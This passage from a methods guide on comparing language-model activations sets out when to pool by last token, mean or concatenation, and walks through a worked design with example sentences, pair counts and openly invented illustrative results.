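| Do they share a property that depends on the whole text, such as being true? | Last token, middle or deep layers | Identical ending and prompt wording |
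| Do they share a property of a short span? | Mean over the span, or best match if its location is unknown | Equal span lengths and positions |

The best evidence for using averages to measure lasting content comes from Acevedo and colleagues' translated sentences, where neighbours overlapped about four times as much with averages as with last tokens. PoolBench also supports averaging for register, though less strongly. None of the head-to-head tests covers language, so the recommendation to average there rests on the reasoning that almost every token in a French text is French.

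For questions about syntax, results on sentences that share a template favour concatenation. These sentences also contain the same kinds of words, so the control should change only the word order.

Comparing activations at a word's own position avoids the influence of the rest of the text, but the word itself then affects the similarity. In Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments, sharing a word raised similarity more than sharing a meaning did, so the baseline should be two uses of the same word with different meanings.

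For questions about the model's next prediction, Mudarisov and colleagues' results on final activations support using the last token. A new study should hold that token fixed, which they did not do. Studying a property that depends on the whole text also requires the last token, according to the results on truthfulness and rhetorical questions. Earlier layers are safer in this case because the next prediction influences them less.

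The recommendation for short spans has the weakest support. Yao and colleagues tried averaging over only the words of the question. On Twitter, this often worked as well as using the last token, and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. On Reddit, where the question could be anywhere in a paragraph, it was usually less stable and often worse. The words of the question may not be enough when the property depends on the surrounding argument. If the span's location is unknown, best match prevents the other tokens from diluting it, but favours longer texts.

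If a question fits more than one row, it makes sense to run and report both comparisons. They use the same activations, so the second takes almost no extra compute.

### A worked procedure

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether topic, syntax or the final word drives similarity in a decoder with 32 layers. The study could use four topics, four sentence structures and four final words, with ten sentences for each of the 64 combinations. Two values of each feature are enough to show the design:

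| Topic and syntax | Final word "yesterday" | Final word "again" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, active | The young chef burned the thick sauce yesterday | The tired baker kneaded the sticky dough again |
| Cooking, passive | The soup was stirred by the waiter yesterday | The bread was sliced by the cook again |
| Sailing, active | The old captain raised the torn sail yesterday | The nervous sailor dropped the heavy anchor again |
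| Sailing, passive | The deck was scrubbed by the crew yesterday | The mast was repaired by the carpenter again |

Sentences on the same topic share no nouns, verbs or adjectives, so shared vocabulary cannot explain much of the effect of topic. The passive sentences all contain "was" and "by", which will add to the effect of syntax. One could measure that contribution by giving the other two structures the same small words in a different order, as in "With a sigh the chef left" and "The chef left with a sigh", both lengthened to eight words.

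Every sentence needs eight tokens so that the same slots line up, which means replacing any word that the tokenizer splits. Each input consists of the same start token, the sentence and a full stop, with no chat template or instruction. The causal mask prevents the full stop from changing the activations before it, so a single run provides the activations of both the final word and the full stop.

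The researcher excludes the start token, which is probably an attention sink, from every comparison and checks each layer for other sinks, especially at full stops.

At each layer, the researcher then compares the sentences in three ways: by the activation of the final word, by the mean of the eight word activations, and by those eight activations joined end to end. The 640 sentences form 204,480 pairs:

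| Features that a pair shares | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 86,400 |
| Topic only | 28,800 |
| Syntax only | 28,800 |
| Final word only | 28,800 |
| Two of the three | 28,800 |
| All three | 2,880 |

The effect of topic is the average cosine similarity of pairs that share only their topic, minus the average for pairs that share nothing. The same calculation gives the effects of syntax and the final word. The pairs that share two features show whether the effects are additive.

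An invented set of activations shows what the results could look like. Suppose that each token has a topic part of length 1, a syntax part of length 2 and a word part of length 3, all perpendicular. The topic part is the same throughout a sentence. The syntax part is different at every position and in every structure, and each word has its own word part. Ignoring the few small words that sentences have in common, pairs that share none of the features score 0, and the effects are:

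| Feature | Final word's token | Mean | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Syntax | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Final word | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A different feature appears to be the main driver of similarity in each comparison, although the activations are the same. With concatenation, syntax contributes most because it matches at eight positions, while the shared final word matches at only one.

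Each way of pooling leaves a different amount of unrelated variation, so an effect's share is easier to compare between columns than its size. Topic accounts for 7% of the three effects combined at the final token, 61% with means and 16% with concatenation. In a real model, unrelated sentences will not score 0, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis after subtracting the average activation over all sentences. Concatenation needs a separate average at each position.

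To test whether topic has a greater effect than chance, the researcher can shuffle the topic labels among sentences with the same structure and final word, which leaves those two features unchanged. Three features, three comparisons and 32 layers make 288 tests, so the p-values need a correction for multiple testing.

If the same feature has the largest effect under all three comparisons, the choice of pooling does not affect the conclusion at that layer. If the comparisons disagree, the pattern suggests where the feature is, and a further check can test that explanation:

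| Result | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The final word leads at its own token but not with means | Its effect stays mostly at one token | Compare the full stops, which are the same in every sentence |
| Topic leads only with means | It is weak at each token but present at all of them | Average over two, four and eight tokens to see whether its effect grows |
| Syntax leads only with concatenation | Its effect depends on matching positions | Shuffle each sentence's activations before joining them |
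| Syntax has a large effect at the full stop | The full stop has taken in the structure of the sentence | Repeat the comparison in an untrained copy of the model |
| All effects almost disappear in some layers | A sink or another shared component dominates | Plot the norms by position and layer |

These patterns will probably change with depth, so the researcher should report the three effects at every layer. Reporting only the layer with the clearest result could make any of the features look like the main driver.
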